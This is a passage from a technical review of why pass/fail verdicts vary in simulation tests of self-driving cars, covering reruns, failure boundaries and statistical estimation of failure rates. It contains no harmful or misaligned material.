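With CARLA's autopilot, the search with one run per scenario found 203 failures to keep to the lane, and the search with ten runs found 611. With Pylot, the number of scenarios in which the car came too close to another vehicle rose from 19 to 66.

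In a deterministic simulator, the extra runs would have added nothing. The comparison therefore shows that a published number of failures depends on how often the researchers ran each scenario. Amini and colleagues also write that the search with ten runs "significantly outperforms" the other, which is less convincing, because ten draws find more failures by arithmetic alone. If a scenario fails with probability p in each run, the probability of at least one failure in ten runs is

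1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

For a scenario that fails 10% of the time, this is 65%.

Ten runs also take ten times as much computing time as one, which the researchers could have used to test new scenarios. At Pylot's rate of 19 failures per 1,000 single runs, 10,000 different scenarios would have produced about 190 failures, nearly three times the 66 they found with the same number of simulations. Rerunning is worth the extra computing time when a tester wants to know how often a particular scenario fails.

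The figures for CARLA's autopilot are also hard to reconcile with the table above. The 408 additional scenarios must have passed in one run and failed in another, so all of them should be hard-flaky. But the researchers found only 60 hard-flaky scenarios in 1,000 for that requirement. The 611 may be a count of something other than distinct scenarios. The Pylot figures are consistent: 66 scenarios failed at least once, and 64 changed their verdict, which leaves two that failed every time.

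### Why the rates differ so widely

How often the verdict changes depends heavily on traffic and road layout. The lane-keeping verdict for BeamNG's autopilot changed in 66.9% of scenarios in a small town with other cars, but in only 0.9% on a single-lane road with no other cars. Both set-ups used the same simulator and driving system.

The rate also depends on the driving system. On lane keeping in CARLA, it was 40% for Transfuser and 1.2% for Pylot. Amini and colleagues suggest that Pylot's conventional controller corrects small errors made by its neural networks, whereas Transfuser's single network passes its errors straight to the steering. This explanation is plausible for lane keeping, but it doesn't hold for every requirement. On distance to other vehicles, Transfuser's rate was slightly lower than Pylot's, although 100 scenarios are too few to confirm such a small difference.

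The simulator's contribution is harder to determine. Amini and colleagues conclude that BeamNG is flakier than CARLA because its rates were far higher when each simulator used its own autopilot. But the autopilots differ, and BeamNG's does not react to traffic lights, so the comparison changes both the simulator and the driving system.

The rate also depends on how testers define a failing test. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that between 1% and 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition. According to Amini and colleagues, that study used the same kind of empty-road test as the BeamNG set-up in which they found a 0.9% rate.

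The verdict rarely changes in easy scenarios, because the car stays far from the failure threshold. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran three lane-keeping systems in three simulators on 16 roads, ten times each. The car's largest distance from the centre of the lane varied by less than 0.7 metres between runs, and no run failed. In their later tests, a run failed if that distance exceeded 2.2 metres. With a variation of 0.7 metres, a sharper bend that brought the car to about two metres from the centre could have produced both verdicts.

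How often the verdict changes depends on which scenarios are counted. In the Apollo experiments, the rate was 3% for all scenarios but 28% for those that had first ended in a collision.

Repeating a test more times reveals more flakiness. Amini and colleagues calculated how many of the scenarios whose measurements varied noticeably they would have identified with fewer than ten runs.

| Runs per scenario | CARLA's autopilot | Pylot | BeamNG's autopilot in traffic |
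|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 44% | 71% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 93% |
| 9 | 95% | 96% | 99% |

Ten runs find 100% by definition, so that figure doesn't show that ten are enough. With CARLA's autopilot, the tenth run revealed another 5%, so an eleventh would probably have revealed more. A scenario that fails in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of passing ten times in a row. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend at least ten runs of at least 30 scenarios as a first check, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. If a scenario shows seven different results in ten runs, they recommend at least 14 runs.

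The computer running the tests can also affect how often verdicts change. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 tests of ordinary Python software, all of which an earlier study had found to be flaky. On new hardware, only 62 changed verdict again, and 61 of the others passed every time in up to 100 runs. Driving simulators may behave differently, but a flakiness rate measured on one computer may not hold on another.

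*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts from the same scenarios in a simple and a detailed simulator, so its percentages are not flakiness rates. The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for a version of Autoware and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner. Each scenario ran only once in each simulator, so part of the disagreement could be variation that would also appear between two runs in the same simulator.

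## Why neighbouring scenarios can receive opposite verdicts

Reruns of a scenario close to the failure threshold often give different verdicts. A small change to such a scenario's starting positions can also reverse the verdict, even in a simulator that produces identical results on every rerun.

### A merge at constant speed

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a merge simple enough to calculate by hand. The ego vehicle is xₑ metres from the point where its road joins a main road, and another car on the main road is xₐ metres from the same point. Both cars keep constant speeds, vₑ and vₐ. A conflict zone extends d metres either side of the merge point, and a collision can happen if both cars are in it at the same time.

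The ego vehicle is in the zone from time (xₑ − d)/vₑ to time (xₑ + d)/vₑ, and the other car's period follows in the same way from its own distance and speed. The two periods overlap if

|xₑ/vₑ − xₐ/vₐ| ≤ d/vₑ + d/vₐ

If both cars travel at the same speed, the speed cancels out and the condition becomes |xₑ − xₐ| ≤ 2d. If d = 5 metres and every overlap counts as a collision, the test fails when the cars' distances to the merge point differ by at most 10 metres. Without any randomness, a difference of 9.95 metres always fails and one of 10.05 metres always passes.

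Now suppose the simulator adds an error to this difference in each run, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres.

| Intended difference | Verdict without error | Failure probability with error | Chance that ten runs include both verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 m | fail | 98% | 21% |
| 9.8 m | fail | 84% | 82% |
| 9.95 m | fail | 60% | 99% |
| 10.0 m | fail | 50% | almost 100% |
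| 10.05 m | pass | 40% | 99% |
| 10.2 m | pass | 16% | 82% |
| 10.4 m | pass | 2% | 21% |
| 11.0 m | pass | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Because of the error, the probability of passing rises gradually as the gap widens, instead of jumping at 10 metres. In this example, reruns of one scenario can disagree and neighbouring scenarios can receive opposite verdicts for the same reason, which is that they lie close to the failure boundary. An engineer who ran the 9.95-metre and 10.05-metre scenarios once each would get opposite verdicts 52% of the time. In 16% of all such pairs of runs, the wider gap would fail and the narrower one would pass, which is the wrong way round.

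The failure probability lies between 2% and 98% only within 40 centimetres of the boundary. If a test set spread the differences evenly between 0 and 40 metres, only 2% of its scenarios would fall in this band, so most of the set would look stable. A program that searches for near misses would pick many more of its scenarios from the band.

The ego vehicle in the merge example never reacts to the other car, yet it passes whenever the difference exceeds 10 metres. Li and colleagues therefore consider a test relevant only if the ego vehicle would fail it by keeping its initial speed.

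### Switching between plans

Real driving systems react, and they often have to choose between distinct plans, such as going first or giving way. Suppose a car needs 3.2 seconds to merge safely ahead of another car but merges whenever it estimates that it has at least 3.0 seconds. It waits and passes the test with 2.9 seconds available, merges and crashes with 3.1 seconds, and merges and passes with 3.3 seconds. The available time therefore has two failure boundaries, one at 3.0 seconds, where the plan changes, and one at 3.2 seconds, where merging becomes safe. If the other car is travelling at 80 km/h, it covers only 4.4 metres in the 0.2 seconds between them, so a tester who moves that car in steps of ten metres could miss the failure.

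Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, found a similar pattern in Apollo. The ego vehicle started from a standstill at the entrance to a main road with a speed limit of 80 km/h, and another stationary car stood at least 90 metres beyond the merge point. When the approaching car started 85 metres away, Apollo waited. At 90 metres it crashed, and at 95 metres it merged safely. In the crash, Apollo set off just as the other car reached the merge point and hit it in the side, which was more than the split-second misjudgement of a gap in the invented example.

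In the invented example and in the Apollo tests, each case has only one verdict. When outcomes vary between reruns of the same case, the plan itself can vary too. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, ran each of their merge tests five times with InterFuser, which combines a neural network with a separate safety module. When the approaching car started 10 metres away, InterFuser waited, and at 12.5 metres it almost always merged safely. At 11.3 metres the verdicts were mixed, and in one case it merged safely twice, waited once and collided twice.

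Some newer driving models write a short explanation with each planned path, which makes changes of plan easier to study. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, tested one such model, Alpamayo R1, on 1,996 recorded driving clips. They disturbed the camera images of each clip in eight ways, such as adding noise or fog or darkening them, and compared the planned paths with those for the clean images, using a measure that aggregates the distances between the paths' 64 points. The paths differed by an average of 4.1 metres in the 66% of the 15,968 comparisons where the explanation stayed the same, and by 21.8 metres in the 34% where it changed.

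How much an explanation's wording changed had almost no correlation with the distance between paths (−0.027). This fits the idea that the model either keeps its plan or jumps to another one. But 71% of the changed explanations still named the same kind of action, so a new explanation does not usually mean a switch from going to yielding.

The size of the jump depended on the situation. When the explanation changed at a stop signal, 11.8% of the paths fell into the two groups with the largest differences, compared with 2.9% when the car was keeping to its lane. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that a switch between stopping and proceeding is rare but has a large effect. Their model planned paths for recorded clips but never drove them, so the experiment can't show how many verdicts would have changed.

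### How small differences grow

A difference can grow without any feedback. A car that drives 0.1 m/s faster than intended is one metre ahead of its intended position after ten seconds. In the merge example, that metre is enough to turn a difference of 9.5 metres into one of 10.5 metres.

Feedback can make a difference grow much faster, or make it disappear. A difference of one centimetre would reach 58 centimetres after ten seconds if it grew by half every second, but would fall to about a millimetre if it shrank by a fifth every second. Steering that brings the car back to the centre of its lane shrinks small differences. Differences are more likely to grow where they change a plan, cause a collision or affect how another road user reacts.

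Such a reaction occurred when Apollo merged at a higher starting speed in the 2024 tests by Li and colleagues. The ego vehicle approached the merge at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and the car on the main road also reacted to it.

- When the other car started 65 to 80 metres from the merge point, it stopped and let the ego vehicle go first in most cases.
- When it started 90 to 150 metres away, it had enough time to move sideways within its lane, and drove past before the ego vehicle merged.
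- From 160 metres, the ego vehicle went first again.

Giving the ego vehicle more room sometimes made it wait, because the extra room let the other car make a different manoeuvre. All of these runs were safe, but if the test had required the ego vehicle to merge within a certain time, the verdict could have changed from pass to fail and back to pass as the distance increased.

An experimenter could measure this growth directly by starting two runs one centimetre apart and recording the distance between the cars at every step. The similarity score of Osikowicz and colleagues can't replace this measurement, because it falls even if the difference between the runs stays the same. Chance and colleagues measured real distances, but without a driving system that could react.

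There is better evidence that verdicts are sensitive to details of how the other cars move. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) examined how verdicts change when a simplified scenario replaces a recorded one. UN Regulation 157, which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, describes test scenarios with a few numbers, such as starting speeds. The researchers took 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs (in which the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one) and 482 cases of hard braking from drone recordings of German motorways. They simulated each manoeuvre at ten following distances, from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds, using four simple driver models in place of a driving system. They then repeated the simulations with several simplified versions of each manoeuvre and compared the verdicts.

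Two of the driver models start to brake only when the time to a collision falls below a threshold. In the cut-outs, their verdicts for the simplified scenarios often differed from those for the recordings. Agreement was much better when the simplified scenario included the average acceleration of the cars ahead. de Gelder and Op den Camp explain that even slight changes in acceleration could alter the outcome for these models. For the other two models, simplified scenarios with constant speeds and instant lane changes reproduced almost none of the failures. But those models rarely failed, colliding only 21 and 23 times in 8,190 simulations of the recorded cut-outs.

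Two scenarios with identical listed parameters can be different tests if the list omits something that affects the verdict. Such an omission may also explain why close neighbours receive opposite verdicts. The study does not show how small a change can flip a verdict, because the simplified scenarios differed from the recordings by varying amounts.

### Passing a harder test and failing an easier one

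In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li and colleagues call a driving system rational if passing a hard test guarantees that it would pass every easier test of the same kind. Testers could skip most tests of such a system.

A criticality order can be used to compare how hard two tests are. Test A is at least as critical as test B if every way of driving that is safe in A is also safe in B. In a merge, bringing the approaching car closer or making it faster removes safe options without adding new ones, so the test becomes harder. Moving the car ahead closer or slowing it down has the same effect.

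In the hardest version of a merge, the approaching car drives at the speed limit L and the car ahead is stationary. For a given starting position and speed of the ego vehicle, only two distances remain: xₐ, from the approaching car to the merge point, and x_f, from the merge point to the stationary car. Merging first is possible if

T ≤ xₐ / L and B ≤ x_f

T is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the merge point, and B is the distance it then needs to stop. If T is 4 seconds and the other car is travelling at 20 m/s, xₐ must be at least 80 metres. A rational system that passes at 80 metres, with just enough room ahead to stop, would also pass at 90 or 200 metres. A tester could then focus on a few cases around the critical values.

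Li and colleagues used this method to test eight driving systems in merges, lane changes, and junctions with yield signs or traffic lights. Apollo, Autoware, and the built-in autopilots of the CARLA and LGSVL simulators are modular, with separate components for tasks such as planning and control. InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser, and LMDrive are end-to-end systems built around neural networks. Five of the eight failed some tests after passing harder ones.

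| Driving system | Scenario type | Share of tests failed although a harder one passed |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | lane change | 3.9% |
| InterFuser | merge | 1.7% |
| InterFuser | lane change | 3.8% |
| Transfuser | merge | 4.2% |
| LMDrive | merge | 4.9% |
| MILE | junction with traffic lights | 7.3% |

These are shares of a test grid that is finer around the point where the system switches from waiting to going, so they don't estimate how often such failures would occur in traffic. The other three systems are not necessarily rational. Autoware, for example, never changed lanes in the lane-change tests, so it could not succeed in a hard lane change and crash in an easier one.

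Apollo waited unnecessarily in 12.7% of the merge tests, even though it had gone first in harder ones. But the most common failures occurred in the transition from waiting to going, often because a system overestimated how quickly it could get through. Such failures occurred in 71.5% of Transfuser's tests at junctions with yield signs.

The two kinds of failure are hard to separate. When the approaching car was at 90 metres, Apollo crashed only in tests with at least 90 metres of free road after the merge point, although it had merged safely with only 5 to 30 metres. These eight crashes are failures on easier tests by the definition of rationality, but Li and colleagues count them as transition failures. These crashes make up the whole 0.80% in that category for Apollo's merges. The shares in the table may therefore be too low.

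A rational system should also treat equally hard tests alike. The researchers found that a system can pass a test and then fail it after they rotate the whole arrangement of cars on the map, with relative distances and speeds unchanged. In another test, LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 metres away. When the researchers added a second car ten metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both, although the added car should not have affected its decision.

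### Restarting a manoeuvre midway

Testers can also run fewer tests by assuming that a successful manoeuvre covers every situation the car passes through. If a car brakes safely from 30 m/s, it has slowed through 27.5 m/s, so a separate test from that speed seems unnecessary. This assumption holds only if the system has what Li and colleagues call determinacy, meaning that a manoeuvre restarted from a state it passed through continues as it did before.

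A system can be deterministic without being determinate. According to the 2024 study, Apollo needs 50.0 metres to stop from 20 m/s. Once it has slowed to 15 m/s, it needs another 20.4 metres, but if the test starts at 15 m/s, it needs 31.7 metres. Apollo could repeat each of these distances exactly in every run, which would make it deterministic, but it would still not be determinate because its stopping distance from 15 m/s depends on whether the test started at that speed.

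Neighbouring scenarios can receive opposite verdicts with Apollo because it increases its braking gradually. With jerk limited to 4 m/s³ and deceleration to 6 m/s², it takes 1.5 seconds to reach full braking. At 27.5 m/s, it travels about 39 metres in that time. A car that has slowed from 30 m/s is already braking when it reaches 27.5 m/s, whereas a car that starts at that speed has yet to begin. Their stopping distances differ by 26.0 metres for Apollo and 22.1 metres for Autoware. Seven of the eight systems lacked determinacy when braking, and all eight did when accelerating.

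In one test with CARLA's autopilot, restarting from an intermediate state changed the verdict. The ego vehicle started 11.05 metres before the conflict zone, approaching a junction with a yield sign at 5 m/s, while another car approached from 27.6 metres away. The ego vehicle accelerated, cleared the junction and stopped safely behind a stationary car. After the first 2.7 metres, it was travelling at 6.3 m/s and the other car was 20.75 metres away. When the researchers started a new test from exactly this state, the autopilot accelerated less and the two cars collided.

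Part of the problem is that the state the researchers restart from includes positions and speeds, but not how hard the car is already braking or accelerating. If it did, Apollo might well continue braking as before. The result still matters to anyone who shortens a test by starting just before the critical moment, because a test that starts with the right positions and speeds but the brakes released can have a different verdict from the full one.

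### Noise or a consistent fault

In the merge example with random error, the car failed with the wider gap and passed with the narrower one in 16% of paired runs. The car follows no irrational rule, so some of the failures that Li and colleagues count as irrational could also be noise. Checking this requires repeated runs, and the team handled the two groups of systems differently.

Only the four end-to-end systems have repeated runs. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (Li et al.) describes five of InterFuser's merge crashes as abnormal because InterFuser had passed harder tests. In each of these five cases, it crashed in only one of five runs. Passing the harder tests is weak evidence that the crashes were abnormal, because a system that fails a harder test 20% of the time still has a 33% chance of passing it five times in a row.

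The pattern of crashes also looks like noise. Four of the five happened in merges from a standstill in which the approaching car started 15 to 40 metres away. Excluding cases with no room ahead, that part of the grid has 78 cases and 390 runs, so about 1% of the runs ended in a crash. If every case had a 1% chance of failing on each run, regardless of its difficulty, about four of the 78 would show a crash in five runs.

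For a system whose verdicts vary, it is more useful to define rationality as having a failure probability that never rises as a test gets easier. InterFuser sometimes crashes in these merges even when it has more room than it needs, but that doesn't show that it violates this definition.

InterFuser's lane-change results are harder to explain as noise. With the approaching car right at the conflict zone, InterFuser crashed in all five runs when a stationary car stood 360 metres ahead, but in none when that car stood 320 or 400 metres ahead. A failure probability of 1% would practically never produce five crashes out of five. Difficulty doesn't explain the result either, because at its top speed of 18 km/h InterFuser would need more than a minute to reach a car 360 metres away, so that car's exact position should not affect the lane change. Some other factor probably differed between these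 cases but stayed the same in every rerun of each case.

For the four modular systems, Li and colleagues report one verdict per test. They switched off the sources of randomness they knew of instead of counting verdicts over several runs. They disabled Apollo's multithreading, made Autoware's components run in a fixed order, set the seed of CARLA's autopilot to 1 and fixed a random driving-style parameter in LGSVL.

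Apollo's passes and crashes nevertheless fall into blocks that would be very unlikely if the verdicts were random. In one series of lane changes at 10 m/s, the other car started 60 metres away. The tests ended in a crash with 40 to 55 metres of room ahead, passed with 60, 65 and 70 metres, and ended in a crash again at all eleven distances from 75 to 320 metres. The irrational behaviour therefore seems to be a consistent fault in this version of Apollo. With multithreading on, the same fault might appear at other distances or only in some runs.

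### Locating the boundary

When two neighbouring scenarios receive opposite verdicts, a single run of each can't show whether the failure probability jumps or rises gradually between them. To find out, *Beyond Infraction Scores* builds failure-boundary profiles by changing one measured factor in steps and running the driving system several times at each step. In one series, two parked cars leave a corridor that narrows in twelve steps from 3.64 metres to fully closed. The researchers measure the corridor and check in the simulator that each object stands within a centimetre of its intended place.

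Two curves are estimated for every driving system. Commitment is the probability that the car attempts to pass at a given width, and competence is the probability that it gets through without touching anything. Estimating them separately distinguishes a car that decides badly from one that decides well but steers badly.

Each curve comes from a logistic fit:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x*)))

Here x is the width, x* is the failure boundary, where the probability is one half, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. If x* were 2.82 metres and β were 10 per metre, the probability would be 12% at 2.62 metres and 88% at 3.02 metres. Random error produces almost the same S-shaped curve in the merge example.

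The simulated car is 1.84 metres wide. TFv6, a neural network that drives with a camera, lidar and radar, has its commitment boundary at 2.82 metres and its competence boundary at 2.84 metres, so it attempts almost exactly the widths it can manage. HiP-AD, which uses six cameras, attempts widths of 2.19 metres or more but passes cleanly only from 2.51 metres. BridgeDrive, a diffusion model, attempts every width, including the closed corridor. It passes cleanly only from 2.90 metres, and in one run it pushed a parked car 55 metres.

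The boundary can also lie within a range of a few centimetres. In another series, a vending machine sticks out 49 to 68 centimetres into the lane. TransFuser++ passes it cleanly at the smallest depths and stops at the larger ones, and the commitment boundary is 54 centimetres.

The researchers use a bootstrap to show how precise a boundary is. They draw a new sample from the existing runs at each width, allowing repeats, and fit the curve again. The spread of the boundary over many such samples gives a 95% interval. TFv6's commitment boundary of 2.82 metres has an interval from 2.59 to 3.06 metres, so its second decimal place means little. Where all failures lie on one side and all passes on the other, there is no slope to fit, so the researchers report the two neighbouring widths between which the outcome changes.

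The main limit is that each driving system had only three runs per width, one for each traffic seed. If all three runs at a width were clean, every bootstrap resample will also contain only clean runs, as if the system were certain to pass. But a car that fails half the time will still pass three times in a row in one case out of eight. The bootstrap interval can therefore understate the uncertainty, which more runs near the boundary would reduce.

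### When one boundary is not enough

A logistic curve can only rise or only fall, so it assumes that a test gets steadily harder in one direction. TFv6's results did not follow this pattern when a vending machine and two waste bins stood at the roadside and reached up to 1.09 metres into an otherwise open road. TFv6 did not drive past them in 20 of 36 runs, including runs at the shallowest settings, where nothing was in its lane. At the deepest setting, which should have been the hardest, it drove past cleanly in every run.

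*Beyond Infraction Scores* suggests that TFv6 reacted to the cluttered scene and not to the depth of the obstruction. The refusals at shallow depths support this. The clean passes at the deepest setting add little, because there were only three runs at that setting. If TFv6 refused at random in 20 of 36 runs, whatever the depth, it would attempt all three runs at about one depth in eleven. The researchers had eleven usable depths, so chance alone would produce about one such depth. At the twelfth, the vending machine fell over as soon as the simulator placed it. The result is therefore good evidence against a single boundary, but not good evidence that TFv6 finds deep obstructions easier.

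The type of object probably matters, as well as how far it reaches into the lane. In one series, fourteen different objects each reached half a metre into the lane and left about eight metres free. TFv6 drove past twelve of them in every run, but in two of three runs each it did not drive past the vending machine or a plastic chair. If these four failures had fallen at random among the 42 runs, the chance of getting two for each of two objects would have been about 0.7%. The researchers want more runs before concluding that the type of object matters.

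A gap of the same width can be easier or harder to pass through depending on which objects form it. SimLingo, a driving model built on a vision-language model, needed 3.38 metres to pass cleanly between the two parked cars, but 2.44 metres were enough between a vending machine and street barriers.

A single boundary fits left turns across oncoming traffic least well. The researchers varied the time gap between the oncoming cars, and several driving systems collided in long gaps as well as short ones. When they varied the gap by changing the oncoming cars' speed, the logistic fit put TFv6's competence boundary at 2.87 seconds, but with an interval from 1.54 to 6.61 seconds, which covers most of the range they tested. These runs do not support treating a four-second gap as safe for TFv6, even though it is above the estimated boundary.

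## Estimating a failure rate from verdicts that vary

The number of runs needed to estimate a car's failure rate depends on whether the tester wants the rate for one scenario, a set of scenarios, or driving on the road.

### One scenario, few runs

The failure probability p of a scenario is the share of runs that would fail if a tester repeated it indefinitely under the same conditions. If every run fails with probability p and no run affects another, the chance of exactly k failures in n runs is

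P(k failures) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For k = 0, the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n passes in a row.

A tester needs to reason in the other direction, from verdicts to p. After n passes and no failures, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n passes in a row would have only a 5% chance:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

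If a test completes ten independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 26%. For a larger number of runs n, all passes, the bound is close to 3/n, and it takes 299 passes to get it below 1%.

If some runs fail, testers can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial formula above. Its lower end is the value of p that gives a 2.5% chance of k or more failures, and its upper end is the value that gives a 2.5% chance of k or fewer.

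| Failures | Observed share | 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 6% to 44% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 20% | 18% to 23% |

The first row is the test that passes seven times in ten, and the second is the Apollo scenario that ended without a collision in 16 of 20 runs. Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many runs.

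### When the runs are not independent

These figures assume that conditions stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested, so the 299 passes would not support a claim about an updated version.

These calculations also assume that the runs are independent, which is false if something carries over from one run to the next, such as a heavy load on the computer. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes this with two numbers: the probability that a run fails, and the probability that it fails if the previous run failed. The two are equal when runs are independent. If they are 10% and 50%, failures come in clusters, and the chance of ten passes in a row rises from 35% to 54%. Ten passes are then weaker evidence of reliability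 than they would be if the runs were independent. Restarting the simulator before every run and mixing the order of scenarios reduce this problem.

In a deterministic simulator with a fixed seed, dependence is complete, so reruns add nothing to the first verdict.

### The average over many scenarios

Testers usually want a failure rate, which is the average of p over a population of scenarios. Suppose they draw S scenarios independently from that population and run each one R times. The share of failed runs differs between scenarios for two reasons: p itself differs, and R runs only estimate it. The two variances add up:

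variance of one scenario's failure share = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / R

Var(p) is the variance of p between scenarios, and E[p(1 − p)] is the average of p(1 − p) over them. The estimated failure rate is the mean of S such shares, so its variance is smaller by a factor of S:

variance of the estimated rate = Var(p) / S + E[p(1 − p)] / (S × R)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same split to tests of language models and calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance. More reruns reduce only the prediction variance.

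As an example, take a population in which 80% of scenarios have p = 0.02 and 20% have p = 0.5.

- The failure rate is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 11.6%.
- Var(p) is 0.8 × (0.02 − 0.116)² + 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.116)² = 0.0369.
- E[p(1 − p)] is 0.8 × 0.0196 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.0657.

The standard error is the square root of the variance of the estimated rate.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
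|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 points |

A tester who ran 100 scenarios ten times each might treat the 1,000 runs as independent. The binomial formula would then give a standard error of 1.0 points, half the true value, and the tester would report a margin of ±2 points instead of ±4. The tester can calculate the standard error correctly just as easily by finding each scenario's failure share and dividing the standard deviation of the 100 shares by the square root of 100.

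### New scenarios or more reruns

If a new scenario costs nothing beyond the time to simulate it, running each scenario once and using as many scenarios as possible gives the most precise failure rate. But engineers may have to build a scenario by hand or check that it is realistic. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the best number of runs per scenario if preparing one costs cₛ and running it costs cᵣ:

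R* = √( E[p(1 − p)] × cₛ / (Var(p) × cᵣ) )

In the example, if preparing a scenario uses as much of the budget as 20 runs, R* is about 6. With a budget equivalent to 3,000 runs, running 115 scenarios six times each gives a standard error of 2.0 points. Running 100 scenarios ten times each gives 2.1, and running 143 scenarios once each gives 2.7. When preparing a scenario uses much more of the budget than running it, a few runs too many per scenario raise the standard error less than too few.

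Zhou and colleagues measured how much repetition helps by having 16 language models attempt 99 programming problems five times each. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14% compared with a single run, because the models either passed all five times or failed all five times on about 80% of the problems. In the driving example, unlimited reruns would narrow the margin by 40%, because a fifth of the scenarios are as unpredictable as a coin toss. Testers can estimate this reduction for their own scenarios from a pilot with two or three runs of each.

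A developer may instead want to know only how often the current software fails on the 220 routes of one benchmark. Other routes don't matter then, so Var(p) / S drops out of the formula and only the second part remains. In the example, the standard error for ten runs of each of 100 scenarios is then 0.8 points, and treating the runs as independent slightly overstates it. The same assumption caused larger errors in the data from Zhou and colleagues, where it gave intervals about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

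When the suite of scenarios is fixed, only reruns can make the estimate of the failure rate more precise. Reruns help most in scenarios that fail about half the time. A scenario that always passes or always fails adds no uncertainty to the estimate.

Many driving benchmarks fit neither case neatly. Their developers chose the routes instead of drawing them at random, but people still use the scores to judge how a car would handle other routes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their programming problems were not drawn at random either, since they took the most recent ones on a website, and they call the wider population an idealisation. They therefore report both calculations.

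### Seeds and variants

A new seed changes the traffic within a scenario but leaves the road layout and the planned event as they were. A thousand seeds can therefore pin down the failure probability of one junction without giving any information about the next junction. If a tester runs S scenarios with K seeds each and repeats every seed R times, the variance has three parts:

variance of the estimated rate = V₁ / S + V₂ / (S × K) + V₃ / (S × K × R)

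V₁ is the variance between scenarios, V₂ the variance between seeds of the same scenario, and V₃ the variance between reruns of the same seed. Only adding new scenarios reduces all three parts of the estimate's variance.

Variants of one template raise the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses it for test prompts that share a template, and uses a standard correction called the design effect:

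design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of variants per template. The correlation ρ is 0 if variants have no more in common than any two tests, and 1 if all variants of a template always get the same verdict. Suppose a program produces 1,000 driving scenarios by making 20 variants of each of 50 junctions, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 6.7, so the 1,000 scenarios give about as much information as 149 independent ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) makes the same point about problem sets for language models. One of those sets has 250 templates that come from only 100 original questions.

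### Weighting by how often situations occur

A precise failure rate for a test suite can still be far from the rate in traffic, because suites contain many difficult situations that drivers seldom meet. To correct for this, a tester estimates the failure probability pₖ for each kind of situation and weights it by wₖ, the share of that situation on the road:

failure rate = sum of wₖ × pₖ

The numbers in this table are invented.

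| Situation | Failure probability | Share of the suite | Share on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 0.01% | one third | 95% |
| Another car cuts in | 1% | one third | 4.9% |
| Pedestrian steps out | 20% | one third | 0.1% |

The average failure rate over the suite is 7%, while the weighted rate is 0.08%. Weighting also makes cut-ins the biggest problem, since they account for 62% of the failures on the road, even though pedestrian scenarios fail 20 times as often.

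In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do not calculate a crash rate from their competency test. The test is modelled on a driving licence test and covers easy and hard cases of each skill, with more cases where the risk is high. In *Part II* (2026), they ran each case three times with Autoware. In unprotected left turns, 2.56% of the runs ended in a collision, which corresponds to 7 of 273. Seven is not a multiple of three, so the verdict must have changed between runs of at least one case. The 2.56% is the collision rate for this selection of left turns and would be different for another selection.

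The weights are hard to obtain because traffic data is scarce and because a driving system influences which situations it meets. For example, other drivers are more likely to cut in front of a car that leaves a large gap ahead or lingers in their blind spots. Weights taken from human driving may therefore be wrong for the system. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) mentions this as a limit on such calculations for systems that drive continuously.

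### Rare failures and the mileage argument

Driving on public roads gives every situation its natural weight, but serious failures are so rare there that testers would have to drive enormous distances. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this argument in 2016 in a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The calculation is the same as for ten passes in a row, with miles in place of runs. Betschinske and colleagues give it in the form used by ISO 21448, a safety standard for driving functions:

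required distance without an event = −ln(α) / A

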